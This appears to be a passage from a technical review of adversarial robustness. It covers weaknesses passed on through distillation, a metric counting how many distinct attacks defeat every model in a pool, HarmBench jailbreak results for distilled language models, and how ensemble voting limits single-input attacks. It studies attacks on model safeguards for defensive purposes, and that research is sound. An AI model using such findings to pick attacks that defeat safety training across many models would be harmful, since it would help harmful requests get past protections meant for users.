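It is less clear that the teacher caused this result. Before this stage, the networks had trained on different splits with random distortions, but now they all trained on the same 240,000 images. The teacher was so accurate that its labels were probably almost identical to the correct ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no comparison group trained on the correct labels, so the shared images alone might explain the result.

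In a controlled experiment on ImageNet, students inherited some of their teacher's weaknesses. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, made adversarial images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher, then tried them on ResNet-18 students. The images fooled a student trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time, and students distilled from the teacher by one of three methods 48–52% of the time. In a similar test with VGG networks, images made on an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often, so distillation had passed on the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than making the students weaker in general.

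The effect is modest, and it disappeared when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, also found that students often learn little that is specific to their teacher. They trained more than 4,000 models, including control groups that learned without a teacher or from a fake one that gave every class the same probability. Real students often resembled the teacher only slightly more than the controls did. Where the resemblance was substantial, it was usually strongest on inputs the teacher got wrong, so a student can inherit its teacher's mistakes disproportionately.

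Models can also share an ancestor without distillation. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studied image classifiers fine-tuned from public pretrained networks. Attackers who had only the public network did almost as well as white-box attackers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared network design, shared pretraining and shared data were all associated with higher transfer, but their relative importance depended on the attack. It's therefore risky to conclude from one type of attack that two models share little.

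### Language models after two rounds of distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also estimated SAR for language models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attack altered a request, and it succeeded against a model if an automatic classifier judged the model's answer harmful. One pool had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The researchers compared the original models in each pool with versions fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions further fine-tuned on outputs from Claude Opus.

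The table gives the average number of distinct attacks per request:

| Pool | Models to defeat | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | All 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | 4 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models | All 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | 3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Both pools became easier to defeat as a whole, but at different stages. The first teacher lowered the number for all eight models by 25% and the number for all six by only 6%. The second teacher lowered them by 6% and 44%, respectively. Other kinds of attack showed the same general trend, though in one of those tests the original models were tested on 25 requests and the distilled models on a separately chosen set of 22.

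These averages don't isolate shared weaknesses, because they also fall when individual models get weaker. If the search never defeats all eight models, the request counts as needing eight attacks. If this happens for half of the requests and the rest need 2.8 attacks on average, the overall average is 5.4. If fine-tuning then weakens the most resistant models so that the search fails on only a quarter of requests, and the others still need 2.8, the average falls to 4.1. That decrease is about as large as the first drop in the larger pool. The average can also fall because a model that already answers the unaltered request counts as defeated without any attack.

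Distillation could plausibly weaken each model in a pool individually. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small language models on harmless data, each from a larger model of the same or a closely related family. When training used the models' normal chat format, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 12% to 20% for Gemma and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without a teacher, raised Qwen's rate to 32%.

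A further complication is that the original members of the pool of six were base models, which have had no safety training and often don't answer questions properly. The classifier may have labeled some of their failed answers harmless. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers could then increase the number of harmful answers simply by teaching the models to respond.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also have some evidence that sharing increased. In a third pool of ten small models, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0% but average individual robustness by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier. But reaching 85% coverage means defeating nine of the ten models, so SAR depends heavily on the most resistant ones. A modest weakening of those models could lower SAR more than it lowers average robustness.

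Researchers could isolate the effect of a shared teacher by fine-tuning a second copy of each pool on the same questions, with a different teacher for each model. They could then compare the pools on requests for which an attacker can defeat every model individually. If the attacker still needed fewer attacks to defeat the pool with one teacher, the shared teacher would be the likely cause.

### Separate systems and combined outputs

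Each model in a pool of separate systems gives its own answer, so an attacker can use one perturbation against some models and another against the rest. In an ensemble, all the models receive the same input and contribute to one answer. If two perturbations each fool a different half of the models, together they defeat the whole pool, but neither fools more than half of the ensemble.

For an ensemble, the useful part of the SAR curve is therefore the part where one input is enough. Let f be the largest share of members that a single permitted perturbation can fool, which is the highest coverage at which SAR equals 1/M. What f implies depends on how the ensemble combines its members:

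| Rule | What f implies |
|---|---|
| Random draw with equal chances | The attacker's best success rate is f |
| Majority vote | A wrong answer is impossible if f is at most half |
| Unanimity with rejection | A wrong answer is impossible if f is below 100% |
| Averaging | A wrong answer is impossible if f is zero |

Except for the random draw, higher values of f don't guarantee that the attack works, because SAR doesn't record which wrong class each member chooses. If three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a different wrong class 0.6, all three are wrong. But their average gives the correct class 0.4 and each wrong class only 0.2, so the ensemble is right. SAR also doesn't measure how far each margin falls, so it can't show whether one badly fooled member will outweigh the others in an average.

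The SAR for the whole pool can fall without making an ensemble weaker. For example, if the best single input against eight models fools three of them and each of the other five needs its own attack, fooling all eight takes six attacks. If four of those five then develop shared weaknesses in two pairs, four attacks are enough. But a single input still fools at most three models, so a majority vote can't give a wrong answer and a random draw fails at most three times in eight.

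An estimated SAR curve gives only a lower bound on f, because a better joint attack might fool more members with one input.

SAR also assumes an attacker who can optimise against every model in the pool. Abdelnabi and Fritz intended their networks for a system that gives different users different models from a set. A larger set makes it harder for an attacker to obtain every model, but SAR doesn't measure this protection.
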